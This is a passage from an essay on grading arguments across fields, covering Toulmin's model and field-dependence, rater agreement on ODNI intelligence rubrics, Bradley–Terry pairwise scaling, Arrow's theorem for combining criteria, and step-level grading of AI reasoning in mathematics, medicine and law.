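Toulmin built his layout by imagining someone who makes a claim and then has to answer a challenger. Verheij (2009), in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, explains its parts using Toulmin's best-known example, an argument about the nationality of a man called Harry. The table shows this argument beside the one for giving encainide to a heart-attack survivor.

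| Part | Question it answers | Legal argument | Medical argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | What are you asserting? | Harry is a British subject. | Encainide will lower this patient's risk of dying. |
| Data | What have you got to go on? | Harry was born in Bermuda. | He has extra heartbeats, a risk factor for death, and encainide suppresses them. |
| Warrant | How do you get there? | A man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. | Removing a risk factor generally reduces the risk. |
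| Backing | Why do you think that? | The statutes on the nationality of people born in British colonies | Trials of other treatments, such as drugs for high blood pressure |
| Qualifier | How strong is the step? | Presumably | Probably |
| Rebuttal | When would the warrant not apply? | Harry's parents were aliens, or he has become an American. | The extra beats are only a symptom, or the drug does harm of its own. |

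Data are facts about the case at hand, whereas a warrant covers every argument of the same type. Toulmin compared this to the courts' distinction between questions of fact and questions of law. He also distinguished data from facts that only rule out a rebuttal. Harry's birth in Bermuda creates a presumption that he is British. If his parents were not aliens, that fact removes one reason to doubt the presumption but would not have created the presumption itself.

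The two arguments have the same form but different backing. A lawyer can check the warrant about Bermuda by reading the statutes, and Parliament could make it false by passing a new one. Whether suppressing extra heartbeats saves lives doesn't depend on legislation, so doctors have to count deaths to find out. Toulmin gave two more warrants with the same wording, that a whale will be a mammal and that a Saudi Arabian will be a Muslim. Biologists defend the first with a system of classification, and the second rests on statistics about religion. He thought these differences in backing explain why standards differ between fields.

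Critics have doubted that an argument needs so many parts. The Dutch scholars Frans van Eemeren, Rob Grootendorst and Tjark Kruiger pointed out that a warrant with backing is a second argument, in which the warrant is the conclusion. They are right about the logic, but the layout is still useful to a grader because it separates the general rule from the facts of the case. The rule was the weak part of the argument for encainide.

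### What "impossible" means in different fields

"Fields of Argument and Modals", the first chapter of Toulmin's book, opens with a joke from the magazine *Punch*. A steward on a Channel boat tells a passenger that he can't be sick in here, and the passenger replies, "Can't I?" The steward means that the rules forbid it, but the passenger takes "can't" to mean that he is physically unable to.

Toulmin distinguished between the *force* of a word like "can't" or "impossible" and the *criteria* for using it. The force is the word's practical implication, which he thought was the same in every field. To call something impossible is to say that it should be ruled out. The criteria are the reasons that justify using the word, and they vary by field. A mathematician rules out a largest prime number because the idea leads to a contradiction, while a solicitor may rule out a lawsuit because the time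 limit has passed.

"Possible" works in the same way. Toulmin imagined someone suggesting that President Eisenhower would play tennis for the United States in the Davis Cup. The idea contains no contradiction, so it is possible by a mathematician's criteria. But anyone discussing the team would consider only top-level players. Verheij notes that this example shows different standards for calling something possible, whereas Toulmin wanted to show that standards for assessing arguments differ.

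To do that, Toulmin extended the distinction to the words we use to grade arguments. *Toulmin's Field-dependency Thesis and the Threat of Relativism* (Pineau, 2013) quotes his conclusion that the standards for assessing arguments depend on the field, while the terms of assessment are "field-invariant in their force". Calling an argument good recommends it in any field, but what makes it good varies from field to field. Toulmin therefore called validity "an intra-field, not an inter-field notion". By "validity" he meant the merit of an argument in general, not just logical validity. The argument about the oysters lacks the certainty of a proof, but he would not have counted that as a fault in an argument about food poisoning.

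If Toulmin is right, law and medicine can share a scale only in the sense that a score means the same thing in both. For example, examiners in both fields could use seven out of ten to mean "accept this with some caution". But the legal and medical arguments they gave a seven might have no quality in common that would justify comparing them.

### McPeck on critical thinking

In *Critical Thinking and Education*, the philosopher of education John McPeck argued that critical thinking is always about some subject, so its standards must come from the field that studies that subject. He wrote that a principle of reasoning in business or law might be a fallacy in science or ethics. He therefore thought that separate courses in logic or critical thinking were misguided, and that students should learn to be sceptical within each discipline.

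Govier replies in *Is a Theory of Argument Possible* that "subject-specific" can mean several things. Nobody denies that we need specialist knowledge to judge many premises. It is also reasonable to think that only people who know a discipline can judge some of its inferences. But McPeck's attack on general courses requires the much stronger claim that *all* standards of inference belong to particular disciplines. An argument could then be invalid only within a discipline, such as law or psychology.

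McPeck's reasoning doesn't establish that each field has its own standards. All thinking is about something, but it doesn't follow that each topic belongs to a single discipline, or that disciplines can't have standards in common. Govier's example is the argument that you shouldn't smoke because you might get lung cancer. Part of its support comes from medical research, and part from ethics or prudence, since it assumes that people shouldn't risk their health unnecessarily.

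The Clark case counts against McPeck's strong claim but supports the moderate one. Inferring guilt from the rarity of the deaths is a mistake in any field, but only someone who knew about cot deaths could judge whether to multiply the two probabilities.

### Walton's argumentation schemes

The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton thought that people in all fields use a limited number of patterns of defeasible argument, such as arguments from analogy or from expert opinion. He called these *argumentation schemes*. In 2008, he, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno published a catalogue of about sixty. Each scheme comes with *critical questions* for testing arguments of that type.

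In an argument from expert opinion, the premises are that someone is an expert in a subject and that this person has made a claim within the subject. The conclusion is that we may take the claim to be true. Walton's questions are, in slightly simplified form:

1. How credible is this person as an expert?
2. Is the person an expert in the field that the claim belongs to?
3. What did the person say that implies the claim?
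4. Is the person trustworthy?
5. Is the claim consistent with what other experts say?
6. What evidence is the person's opinion based on?

In Toulmin's terms, the scheme is a warrant and the questions are ways to find rebuttals. At Sally Clark's trial, the second question would have highlighted that Roy Meadow, a professor of paediatrics, was giving an opinion about probability. The sixth would have led the court to the warning in the study he had used.

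Kelvin is a harder case. He was a credible, honest expert on heat who said exactly what he meant and published his evidence. Only the fifth question raises a serious doubt, because many geologists thought the Earth was far older than he claimed. But Kelvin could have replied that geologists such as Andrew Ramsay were not experts on heat conduction, so a grader using the fifth question has to decide whose disagreement matters.

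Walton's questions make sense in any field, which is further evidence against McPeck's strong claim. Graders can use them to decide what to investigate, but not to calculate a mark, because the list doesn't specify how much each answer should count. If an expert is lying, that alone ruins the argument, but an argument that does slightly badly on three questions may still be quite strong.

### Astrology and the problem of relativism

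Suppose an astrologer predicts a divorce from the position of Saturn, and other astrologers agree that this is a good argument by the standards of astrology. An astronomer calls it a bad argument. If all standards belong to fields, each side has applied its own. The astronomer might say that astronomy has better standards, but would have to rely on some field's standards to show that.

Godden (2009), in *The Epistemic Utility of Toulmin's Argument Fields*, thinks Toulmin's view implies that nobody could call an argument simply bad, only bad by the standards of some field. Godden accepts that Toulmin did not think facts vary from field to field. But on Toulmin's view, whether the facts justify a conclusion does vary, and that is what a grade for reasoning should measure.

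Toulmin criticised relativism in his later work, and other philosophers have tried to show that his theory avoids it. Hitchcock and Verheij (2006) describe four such attempts in their *Introduction* to a volume of essays on his model. They remark that, judging by an address Toulmin had recently given, these writers are trying to rescue him from himself. Pineau concludes that the theory does lead to an unacceptable relativism.

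Godden also complains that nobody agrees what a field is. Toulmin gave several answers, which Godden had collected in *On Toulmin's Fields And Wittgenstein's Later Views On Logic* (2002). In one chapter, two arguments belong to the same field if their data and conclusions are of the same "logical type", a term he never properly explained. In another, fields differ because they deal with different sorts of problem. He later linked fields to the places where people argue, such as courts and scientific meetings. Other scholars have identified fields with subjects, audiences, academic disciplines or practices. One of them, Charles Willard, joked that the concept's most attractive feature is that "it can be made to say virtually ...".

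A grader who must apply the standards of an argument's own field can't begin until someone decides which field that is. In the Clark case, a paediatrician used a statistic to persuade a jury, so the argument could belong to medicine, statistics or law. Statisticians and the judges at the first appeal disagreed about how much the argument's errors mattered.

Martínez García (2024), in *Toulmin's 'argument fields'*, replies that Toulmin used "field" loosely, not as a technical term. He applied it to anything from law to conversations about sport because he wanted philosophers to pay attention to context. She thinks critics find relativism in his work partly because they treat fields as separate, with clear borders. This is a plausible reading of Toulmin, who showed little interest in defining the word even after others had spent years arguing about it. But it doesn't help a grader when overlapping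 contexts call for different standards.

### Do fields supply standards or information?

Bermejo-Luque (2005) defends Toulmin in *Toulmin's Model of Argument and the Question of Relativism* by arguing that specialists have more information than other people but not different standards. She takes the warrant of an argument to be the particular statement "if this reason is true, then so is this claim". On her account, an argument in any field is good if its reason and its warrant are both true, or at least highly plausible.

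Her example is the argument that John has a mutation in the BMPR2 gene, so he will probably develop pulmonary hypertension (high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs). A doctor can assess this argument more easily than a layperson because the doctor knows the research linking the mutation to the disease. But a layperson could learn about that research too. By the same reasoning, we can reject the argument about Saturn without becoming astrologers if we find that couples with Saturn in that position don't usually divorce.

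The medical example also shows how easily a warrant can go beyond the evidence for it. Bermejo-Luque supports the warrant with the statement that the mutation is *associated* with the disease. That would be true if one carrier in ten fell ill and hardly anyone else did, but then John would probably stay healthy. To justify saying that he will probably fall ill, we need to know what proportion of carriers develop the disease.

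Godden likes her general approach but doesn't think it saves Toulmin. It relies on the idea that a word like "impossible" has the same force everywhere while its criteria vary, and he argues that this runs together two meanings of the word:

- If "impossible" covers every kind of impossibility, its force varies too. An engineer rules out what is technically impossible, but a theoretical physicist may still need to consider it. Immanuel Kant argued that space could not be non-Euclidean, and physicists were right to consider the possibility anyway.
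- If we mean *physically* impossible, the force may be the same everywhere, but so are the criteria. Lawyers and physicists have to accept the same test of what is physically impossible.

Godden also argues that if the criteria for "true" varied between fields, Ramsay and Kelvin would not have been disagreeing about the age of the Earth. Ramsay thought that the Earth could be far older than Kelvin's upper limit, and his view could be true in geology while Kelvin's was true in physics. But the two men were obviously disagreeing, and at most one of them could be right.

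This is a strong argument against anyone who thinks that truth depends on the field, but Bermejo-Luque doesn't think it does. She says that even a field's accepted claims need further justification when someone challenges them. Her account therefore avoids relativism, but it also gives up much of what made Toulmin's view distinctive, because if only the information differs between fields, they share a common standard.

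### Judging warrants by their reliability

Godden proposes doing without fields and judging each warrant by its *reliability*, meaning how well it leads from true premises to true conclusions. He thinks reliability is objective, but that people can reasonably demand more or less of it depending on their purpose. An argument about what a rock is made of might be good enough for geology but not for gemology, because geologists can accept a larger margin of error.

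Suppose a quick test identifies minerals correctly 95 times out of 100. A geologist mapping a hillside might be satisfied with that, while a jeweller about to buy a diamond might not. They can agree on how accurate the test is and still disagree about whether that is accurate enough.

Much of the apparent difference in standards is a difference in how much evidence is required before accepting a conclusion. A civil court can find against a builder on evidence too weak to convict him of a crime. McPeck said that a principle of reasoning in law might be a fallacy in science, and the presumption of innocence is a plausible example. Courts treat people as innocent until proven guilty, but it would be reckless to treat every new drug as safe until proven harmful. The presumptions differ because convicting an innocent person is usually thought worse than acquitting a guilty one, while approving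 a dangerous drug may be worse than delaying a safe one.

We can also use reliability to criticise astrology without assuming the standards of astronomy. In 1985 the physicist Shawn Carlson published a test in *Nature* in which astrologers received a person's birth chart and three personality profiles, one of them that person's. They had expected to pick the right profile at least half the time, but did so only about a third of the time, as they would have by guessing. An astrologer could dispute how Carlson ran the test, but not by saying that astrology has its own idea of a correct match.

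Toulmin's point about backing still holds on this view. James Freeman, as Hitchcock and Verheij describe his proposal, sorts warrants by how people find out that they are reliable, rather than by field. Some warrants depend on pure reasoning, some on observation, some on the rules of an institution and some on values. The warrant about Harry depends on an institution's rules, and the one about heart drugs on observation. Lawyers and doctors therefore need different evidence to show the same thing, that a warrant is reliable.

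However, it is often hard to say which warrant to test. Bermejo-Luque discusses an old textbook example: "She's red-haired, so she's probably quick-tempered." The warrant might be a general rule about red-haired people, red-haired women, or anyone with an unusual hair colour, and each rule could have a different success rate. The heart-drug argument has the same problem. Its broad warrant about risk factors looked fairly reliable in 1987, but the narrower one, that suppressing extra beats with drugs like encainide reduces deaths, failed its first adequate test.

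A warrant's reliability also depends on where people use it. In the previous section's medical test example, the warrant "a patient who tests positive has the disease" is usually right in the clinic where the disease is common and usually wrong in the one where it is rare. Robert Pinto, another contributor to the 2006 volume, therefore ties a warrant's reliability to the typical circumstances in which people rely on it. An estimate of the warrant's reliability from a specialist clinic could be dangerously wrong for a family doctor.

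For some warrants, nobody has an independent way to count the successes. A judge might reason that a rule against vehicles exists to protect pedestrians, so it covers bicycles. To measure how often reasoning from a rule's purpose leads to the right decision, researchers would need a list of right decisions. Lawyers could draw one up only by arguing about the cases, and some of them would use the reasoning being tested. Researchers could count how often higher courts agree with such rulings, but that would measure only agreement between judges.

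Reliability can therefore serve as a common measure for fields that use different evidence and set different thresholds, at least where someone can check the conclusions. But we can infer little about one warrant's reliability from another's, so each needs its own estimate. A single court judgment or medical report may use dozens of warrants, and researchers have measured the reliability of very few of them. For the rest, a grader has to rely on the judgment of people who have seen many similar arguments and know whether their conclusions turned out to be right.

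## The view that trained judges can build a scale

Experienced judges, doctors and examiners can often tell a good argument from a bad one without being able to state a general test. Perhaps a scale doesn't need a general test either. If trained people who follow the same procedure give matching marks to the same arguments, they may have measured something real.

Thermometers are an encouraging precedent. In the early eighteenth century Daniel Fahrenheit made thermometers whose readings agreed with one another. Physicists did not understand what heat was until more than a hundred years later, and they used consistent measurements like these to work it out.

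In *Are There Methods of Informal Logic?*, the philosopher Hans Hansen imagines a researcher with a grant to judge all the published arguments about wind farms. The only assistants available are graduate students with no training in evaluating such arguments. If they rely on intuition, their verdicts will probably vary widely, so they need a method. Hansen says a method has *subjective reliability* if trained people who use it reach the same verdicts, and *objective reliability* if those verdicts are correct. Subjective reliability is much easier to test, because researchers can compare people's verdicts without knowing which are right.

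### Nine standards for intelligence reports

The US government has tried this on a large scale. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons in 2002, Congress passed a law requiring regular reviews of intelligence reports. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, issued a set of standards in 2007 as Intelligence Community Directive 203. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the revised version, lists nine things that a report should do:

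1. describe the quality and credibility of its sources, data and methods;
2. express and explain its uncertainties;
3. distinguish evidence from assumptions and judgements;
4. analyse alternatives;
5. be relevant to its readers and address the implications;
6. argue clearly and logically;
7. explain how its judgements have changed since earlier reports, if they have;
8. make accurate judgements;
9. use charts, maps and other visual material where appropriate.

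At Sally Clark's trial, the third standard would have exposed the assumption that the deaths were independent, and the fourth would have required the prosecution to consider infection. None of the standards mentions a particular subject, so the agencies can apply them to reports on anything from extremism to shortages of contraceptives. The directive also fixes the meaning of some words, so an analyst who calls an event "likely" must mean that its probability is between 55 and 80 per cent.

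ODNI wrote a 26-page rubric for marking reports against the standards. It isn't public, but Tim van Gelder, who belongs to a research group that has studied it, describes how it works. Raters mark a report as poor (0), fair (1), good (2) or excellent (3) on every standard except the eighth, and add written comments. Two raters agree on an evaluation, and a third checks it. The eighth standard, "accuracy", has the levels "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned". These describe how the analyst expressed a judgement, so a report can do well on accuracy before anyone knows whether its judgements were right.

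ODNI evaluates hundreds of reports from all the agencies, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's website. Bishop (2024) writes in *Benchmarking Best Practices* that analysis has improved steadily as measured by these evaluations. This is weak evidence of better reasoning, because analysts who know the rubric may just have learned to write what raters look for.

### How closely fifteen raters agreed

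Van Gelder's group, the SWARM Project at the University of Melbourne, recruited 15 people with postgraduate training in the humanities and experience of marking essays. None had used the intelligence rubric before. They spent two hours practising on sample reports and discussing their differences until they seemed to share an interpretation. Over four days, each then marked the same 64 reports without discussion. The reports offered solutions to four invented intelligence problems. The researchers left out the seventh standard because the reports had no earlier versions.

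The researchers measured agreement with the *intraclass correlation*. Some reports get higher marks than others partly because most raters think they are better, and partly because of who happened to mark them. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation that comes from the reports:

ICC = V(reports) / (V(reports) + V(raters)).

V stands for variance, a measure of how spread out a set of numbers is. V(reports) is the variance of the average marks that a very large group of similar raters would give. V(raters) is the variance of the differences between individual raters' marks and those averages. The ICC would be 1 if all raters agreed on each report's mark, and 0 if the marks depended entirely on who gave them.

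The ICC for a single rater was 0.366, which statisticians conventionally call poor. Almost two-thirds of the variation in individual marks came from the raters. The ICC rose to 0.608 when the researchers averaged the marks of three raters, and to 0.897 when they averaged the marks of all 15.

| Raters averaged | ICC found | ICC predicted from 0.366 | Chance that the better of two reports gets the higher mark |
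|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.366 | – | 71% |
| 2 | 0.498 | 0.536 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.608 | 0.634 | 78% |
| 15 | 0.897 | 0.896 | 90% |

The last column gives the chance that the better of two randomly chosen reports gets the higher mark when different raters mark them. The "better" report is the one a very large panel would prefer, and the calculation assumes that marks follow a bell curve. Tossing a coin would give 50 per cent, so an analyst whose report goes to a single rater can reasonably complain that the result depends on luck.

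### Why averaging helps

The predictions in the table come from a formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. Suppose each mark is the sum of two parts,

mark = T + e,

where T is the report's average mark from a very large panel and e is one rater's departure from it. If the raters work independently, their departures partly cancel out. The sum of k independent departures has k times the variance of one. Dividing the sum by k to get the average divides its variance by k², so the variance of the average departure is V(raters)/k.

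The variance of T doesn't change, because every rater is marking the same reports. The ICC for an average of k marks is therefore

V(reports) / (V(reports) + V(raters)/k).

If r is the ICC for one rater and the total variance of single marks is 1, then V(reports) is r and V(raters) is 1 − r. Putting these in and multiplying top and bottom by k gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

ICC for k raters = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

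With r = 0.366 and k = 3, the formula gives 1.098 / 1.732, or 0.634. The study's figure is slightly lower, but well within the margin of error. The gains from adding raters shrink quickly under this formula. Going from one rater to three adds about 0.27 to the ICC, while raising the ICC from 0.90 to 0.95 would take about 17 more raters.

This result supports the view that judges can build a scale. People who agree poorly as individuals can produce quite consistent marks as a panel, and an organisation can use the formula to estimate how large a panel it needs.

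### Errors that the whole panel shares

Averaging removes only the departures that differ from rater to rater. If all the raters give extra credit to a report with neat headings, that credit becomes part of T, and the ICC counts it as a real difference between reports.

Suppose single marks have a variance of 100, of which 36.6 comes from differences between the reports, as in the study. Of that 36.6, suppose only 20 reflects the quality of the reasoning and the other 16.6 reflects neat layout. The ICC is still 0.366 for one rater and 0.897 for fifteen. Even with a thousand raters, 45 per cent of the variation in average marks would come from layout.

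Some of the Melbourne raters suspected something like this. One complained that the rubric rewarded writers for adding headings and separating information, even when they did it badly. Another said that a report could score very highly without answering the question. Raters can also share far more serious errors. In 1895 a panel of specialists might have agreed almost perfectly on a high mark for Kelvin's calculation of the Earth's age.

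Training can increase agreement without removing shared errors. In an earlier study by the same group, *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (2018), Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman gave 41 postgraduate students the rubric, half an hour to read it and no practice. The ICC for the average of three students was 0.294. A second set of students first spent 45 minutes in groups of two or three, agreeing on marks for a practice report. Their ICC was 0.612, but it came from only ten reports, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from near 0 to about 0.9.

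The improvement is hard to interpret because students who had practised together then marked the same report. If practising together had made one group strict and another generous, the two groups would give very different marks to equally good reports. This would register in the ICC as agreement about the reports. But the students' marks also moved closer to those of the project's experts, with the correlation rising from 0.29 to 0.61. Group habits alone would not explain that, so the training probably helped.

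ODNI's own procedure has a similar weakness. Its two raters discuss a report before agreeing on an evaluation. This may correct a careless reading, but the more persuasive rater may also pass a mistake on to the other. The Spearman–Brown formula applies only to independent errors, so it overstates the benefit of a second rater who follows the first.

Neither study involved a real dispute, but one arose at the CIA when its director, John Ratcliffe, ordered the agency to withdraw or revise 19 reports. An outside board had reviewed hundreds and objected to those 19. The agency said it was removing bias and restoring objectivity. According to The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, several former intelligence officials read the three reports that the CIA published in redacted form and found no fundamental flaws. The article's writer, who once reviewed the President's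 daily intelligence briefing, agreed. Politics may explain this disagreement better than any defect in the standards. But the officials had far more experience than the Melbourne raters, and they still reached the opposite conclusion from the board about whether the reports met professional standards.

### What the criteria measure together

If all the criteria measure good reasoning, marks on one should tend to rise with marks on the others. The Melbourne researchers tested this with *Cronbach's alpha*, which is high when marks on the criteria rise and fall together. It applies the same reasoning as the Spearman–Brown formula, but to criteria instead of raters. The average alpha was 0.606, which statisticians consider questionable. With eight criteria, this corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.16 between pairs of criteria.

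Alpha is an awkward statistic here because the researchers calculated it separately for each report and then averaged the results. Within one report, only the raters vary, so the average shows whether raters who were generous on one criterion were generous on the others. It doesn't show whether reports that describe their sources well also have logical arguments, which would matter more to anyone designing a scale.

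The criterion for visual material caused the most trouble. Removing it raised the ICC for three raters from 0.608 to 0.759, almost as much as doubling the number of raters would have. This seems sensible, since a chart is rarely essential to good reasoning. But removing "accurate judgements" would also have raised alpha, and van Gelder regards that standard as the heart of good intelligence. A designer who kept only the criteria whose scores correlated best could consistently measure something less important.

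Van Gelder has several other criticisms of the rubric:

- It encourages *box-ticking*. To decide whether a report separates evidence from assumptions properly, a rater has to work out what its assumptions are. A tired rater may just check that the report contains a section on assumptions.
- Some standards cover too much. A report might describe its sources meticulously and say nothing about its methods, but the first standard allows only one mark for both.
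- Other standards overlap. Intelligence analysts often argue that one explanation is the best available, and they can't do that logically without considering alternatives. The fourth and sixth standards then reward the same work twice.
- The 26 pages are too little guidance for a novice and too much for an expert, who can often go straight to the important flaw.

He suggests that starting from full marks and subtracting points for each problem may be quicker, as raters do for some kinds of evidence under medicine's GRADE system. His most serious criticism is that nobody has an independent measure of the quality of intelligence reports to compare with the raters' marks. Without one, raters can show that they agree, but not that the rubric measures quality.

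### Marking law examinations

Other graders have agreed more closely. For *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School* (1968), 16 American law schools set the same one-hour essay question in their contract law exams. The professor at each school supplied five answers, and each of the 16 professors graded all 80 on a five-point scale. They agreed closely. Students who did well on this question also tended to do well in the course, with a correlation of 0.71.

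The professors had an easier task than the Melbourne raters. All 80 answers were about the same question, in a subject that every professor taught, so the professors probably had similar ideas of which points a good answer should include. The Melbourne raters marked solutions to four different problems in an unfamiliar field, using criteria that could apply to any subject. If the professors agreed because they all knew contract law, we can't expect them to agree as closely about medical arguments, and a common scale needs graders who agree outside their own subjects too.

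AI models can now be used as judges too. In *Grading Machines*, Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues (2026) used language models to mark law examinations in four subjects. With a detailed rubric, the models' grades correlated with the human grader's at up to 0.93. However, an ordinary correlation ignores differences in strictness. A model that gave every student ten marks fewer than the professor did would have a perfect correlation with the professor but a lower ICC, at least in the form that the Melbourne group used. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, said it was impossible to know whether the people or the models had graded better, according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Daniel Schwarcz Quoted in Reuters About AI’s Ability* (2025).

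### Turning comparisons into numbers

A strict examiner might give two essays four and six out of ten, and a generous one might give them seven and nine, but both agree that the second essay is better. Some researchers therefore show graders two pieces of work at a time and ask only which is better. *multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* compares this method with ordinary marking, using English essays from secondary-school examinations.

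To grade arguments in this way, we could ask "Which is better justified?" The *Bradley–Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns the answers into numbers. It gives each argument a strength s, so that

odds that graders prefer A to B = s(A) / s(B).

Suppose a panel of 60 lawyers compares three arguments that a bicycle is a "vehicle" under a rule for a public park. One relies on precedent, one on pedestrian safety, and one on a dictionary. Forty of the lawyers prefer the precedent argument to the safety argument, odds of 2 to 1. Forty-five prefer the safety argument to the dictionary argument, odds of 3 to 1. Only the ratios matter, so we can set the strength of the dictionary argument at 1. The safety argument then has a strength of 3, and the precedent argument has a strength of 6.

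If these numbers are right, the lawyers should also prefer the precedent to the dictionary by 6 to 1, or about 51 to 9, which we can test. If they do, one scale describes all three choices. If most of them prefer the dictionary, the choices form a cycle and no set of strengths can fit them. Real results rarely match the prediction exactly, so we use a computer to find the strengths that make the observed choices most probable.

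Now suppose 60 doctors compare three arguments for prescribing a heart drug. One relies on a randomised trial, one on the drug's effect on a risk factor, and one on the recovery of a single patient. The doctors happen to split in the same way, 40 to 20 and 45 to 15. This table shows the strengths:

| Legal argument | Strength | Medical argument | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | 6 | Randomised trial | 6 |
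| Pedestrians' safety | 3 | Effect on a risk factor | 3 |
| Dictionary | 1 | One patient's recovery | 1 |

The precedent and the trial both have a strength of 6 only because we set the weakest argument in each list at 1, so the equal numbers don't show that the two arguments are equally good. If we multiply all the medical strengths by 10, they become 60, 30 and 10, and the model still predicts the same choices between medical arguments. More comparisons *within* law or *within* medicine can't determine which set of medical strengths to use. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplying becomes adding, the two lists have no common zero point.

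Someone therefore has to compare a legal argument with a medical one. Suppose people who know both fields prefer the risk-factor argument to the safety argument by 4 to 1. The risk-factor argument then has a strength of 12 on the legal scale, and the trial has 24. All six arguments are now on one scale, but only one comparison connects the two fields. To test that connection, the same people can compare the trial with the precedent. They should prefer the trial by 4 to 1 as well, and if they are evenly divided, the connection has failed.

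This approach could fail because the model measures how consistently graders prefer one argument to another, which isn't quite the same as how much better it is. If graders know what to look for, nearly all of them may notice a small difference. So if doctors have clearer shared criteria than lawyers, the same difference in quality will produce a bigger gap in measured strength between medical arguments than between legal ones. The two fields' scales would then differ in their units as well as their zero points. Pairwise comparison also doesn't protect against shared errors, because graders who all like neat headings will prefer the argument that has them.

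### Adding the criteria into one mark

A rubric produces a separate mark for each criterion, and anyone who wants a single grade has to combine them. Van Gelder says the ODNI rubric contains no method for doing so. The choice of method can decide which argument wins. Consider two reports:

| | Sources | Uncertainty | Alternatives | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Report B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

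Report A is excellent except for its logic, which is only fair. Report B is good throughout and has excellent logic. Each of these methods has something to be said for it:

| Method | Report A | Report B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the marks | 10 | 9 | A |
| Count logic twice, then add | 11 | 12 | B |
| Multiply the marks | 27 | 24 | A |
| Use the lowest mark | 1 | 2 | B |

Adding the scores treats all the criteria as equally important, but the use of charts probably matters less than logic. Giving logic extra weight is reasonable, but somebody has to choose the weight, and the right one may depend on the report's purpose. Addition also lets a report make up for terrible logic with excellent scores on other criteria. Multiplying the scores prevents this, since a zero for logic makes the total zero, but a report with no charts might also get a total of zero. Taking the lowest score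 as the total matches L. Jonathan Cohen's proposal that a claim is only as well supported as its weakest part.

Another way to combine marks is to set a minimum for each criterion at each overall grade. Marcoci and colleagues tried a system like this as well as simple addition. Among the students who had practised, the ICC for three raters was 0.491 with minimum levels and 0.612 with addition. With only ten reports, this difference could easily be due to chance, but the level of agreement for a rubric does depend on how the marks are combined.

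### Arrow's theorem and the size of the steps

The philosopher Samir Okasha argued in 2011 that the difficulty goes deeper than choosing weights. Thomas Kuhn had written that scientists judge theories by their accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, and that no fixed rule combines these criteria. Okasha noticed that this resembles an election in which each criterion is a voter who ranks the theories. The economist Kenneth Arrow had proved around 1950 that no voting method can meet a short list of reasonable conditions when there are three or more candidates. Applied to criteria, the conditions are:

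- The method gives a consistent overall ranking, whatever the rankings on the separate criteria.
- If one argument is better than another on every criterion, it is better overall.
- The overall order of two arguments depends only on how each criterion ranks those two.
- No single criterion always decides the result.

A simple case shows the trouble. Suppose we rank three reports by asking which of each pair is better on most criteria:

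| | Sources | Alternatives | Logic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report X | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Report Y | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Report Z | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

X beats Y on sources and logic. Y beats Z on sources and alternatives. But Z beats X on alternatives and logic, so the method produces no winner. Arrow proved that every other method using only the order of the reports on each criterion also breaks at least one of the conditions.

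The usual reply is that marks can contain more information than a ranking. The totals in the last column rank X first, Z second and Y third, so the order doesn't go in a circle. Adding the marks avoids the circle because the totals reflect how far apart the reports are. For example, X is well ahead of Y on sources but only just behind Z on logic. The economist Amartya Sen had worked out this kind of solution for voting, and Okasha himself discusses it as a solution for science.

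This is a good reply if a step from "fair" to "good" is worth a definite amount and we can compare a step on sources with a step on logic. But the words "fair", "good" and "excellent" establish only an order. Suppose we decide that "good" is closer to "excellent" than to "fair", and give it 2.5 points instead of 2. Report A still has 10 points, but Report B now has 10.5 and wins, even though we haven't changed the order of the labels or given any criterion more weight.

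The Melbourne raters had trouble with these steps. Some found the gap between "fair" and "good" too wide and wanted a level in between. Others said they needed to know how much each criterion counted, and the researchers worried that raters were applying their own weights.

A panel could estimate the weights by comparing whole reports in pairs and finding the weights that best predict its choices. These weights would be less arbitrary, but they would reflect that panel's priorities. Lawyers might care more about sources and doctors more about alternatives, so the same marks would get a different total in each field.

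Publishing the separate marks without a total may be safest. Van Gelder considers this a perfectly good way to use the rubric, although he expects managers to want one number. Readers can then see that Report A has weak logic and decide how much that matters. But they can rank two reports from the separate marks alone only when one is at least as good as the other on every criterion, so they can't tell from the marks whether Report A is better than Report B.

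## Whether a grade means the same in mathematics, medicine and law

An examiner who marks a line of a proof "correct" usually means that it must be true if the earlier lines are, while a doctor who marks a line of a diagnosis "correct" usually means that a competent colleague could have reasoned the same way. A common scale would have to treat these as the same mark. Since 2025, researchers have collected many such marks in mathematics, medicine and law, mostly to test how well AI models reason. Their studies allow some comparison between the fields.

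### Marking one step at a time

In *step grading*, someone splits a text into steps, often a sentence or two each, and a grader marks each step given the question and the earlier steps. This locates mistakes and catches bad reasoning that ends in a right answer. In an example from *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the fifth step of a diagnosis cites a made-up blood test result. Two later steps rely on it, but the final diagnosis, a rare tumour, is correct, so a grader who looked only at that would give full marks.

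Experts are slow and expensive, so AI developers train models to do the marking. A *process reward model* estimates the probability that the latest step is correct, given the question and the steps so far. It learns from steps that people have already marked. Freja, Catak and colleagues note in *EvalQReason* (2026) that an influential model of this kind for mathematics learned from more than 800,000 human marks.

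Omissions are hard to mark this way. If a doctor forgets to ask about allergies, there is no step to mark wrong, so the grader has to mark down a later step that needed the answer. A grader that Zheng and colleagues trained on medical reasoning caught 97.5 per cent of the steps with wrong quantities, but only 53 per cent of those with a missing prerequisite. Legal arguments raise the same problem. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025) treats a wrong conclusion from correct premises as a sign that a premise is missing, much as a deductivist would. It also reports that automatic graders struggle to identify whether the stated reasons are sufficient.

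Recent studies have used quite different definitions of a correct step:

| Kind of text | A step is correct if | What the mark is checked against |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | It follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule | The kernel |
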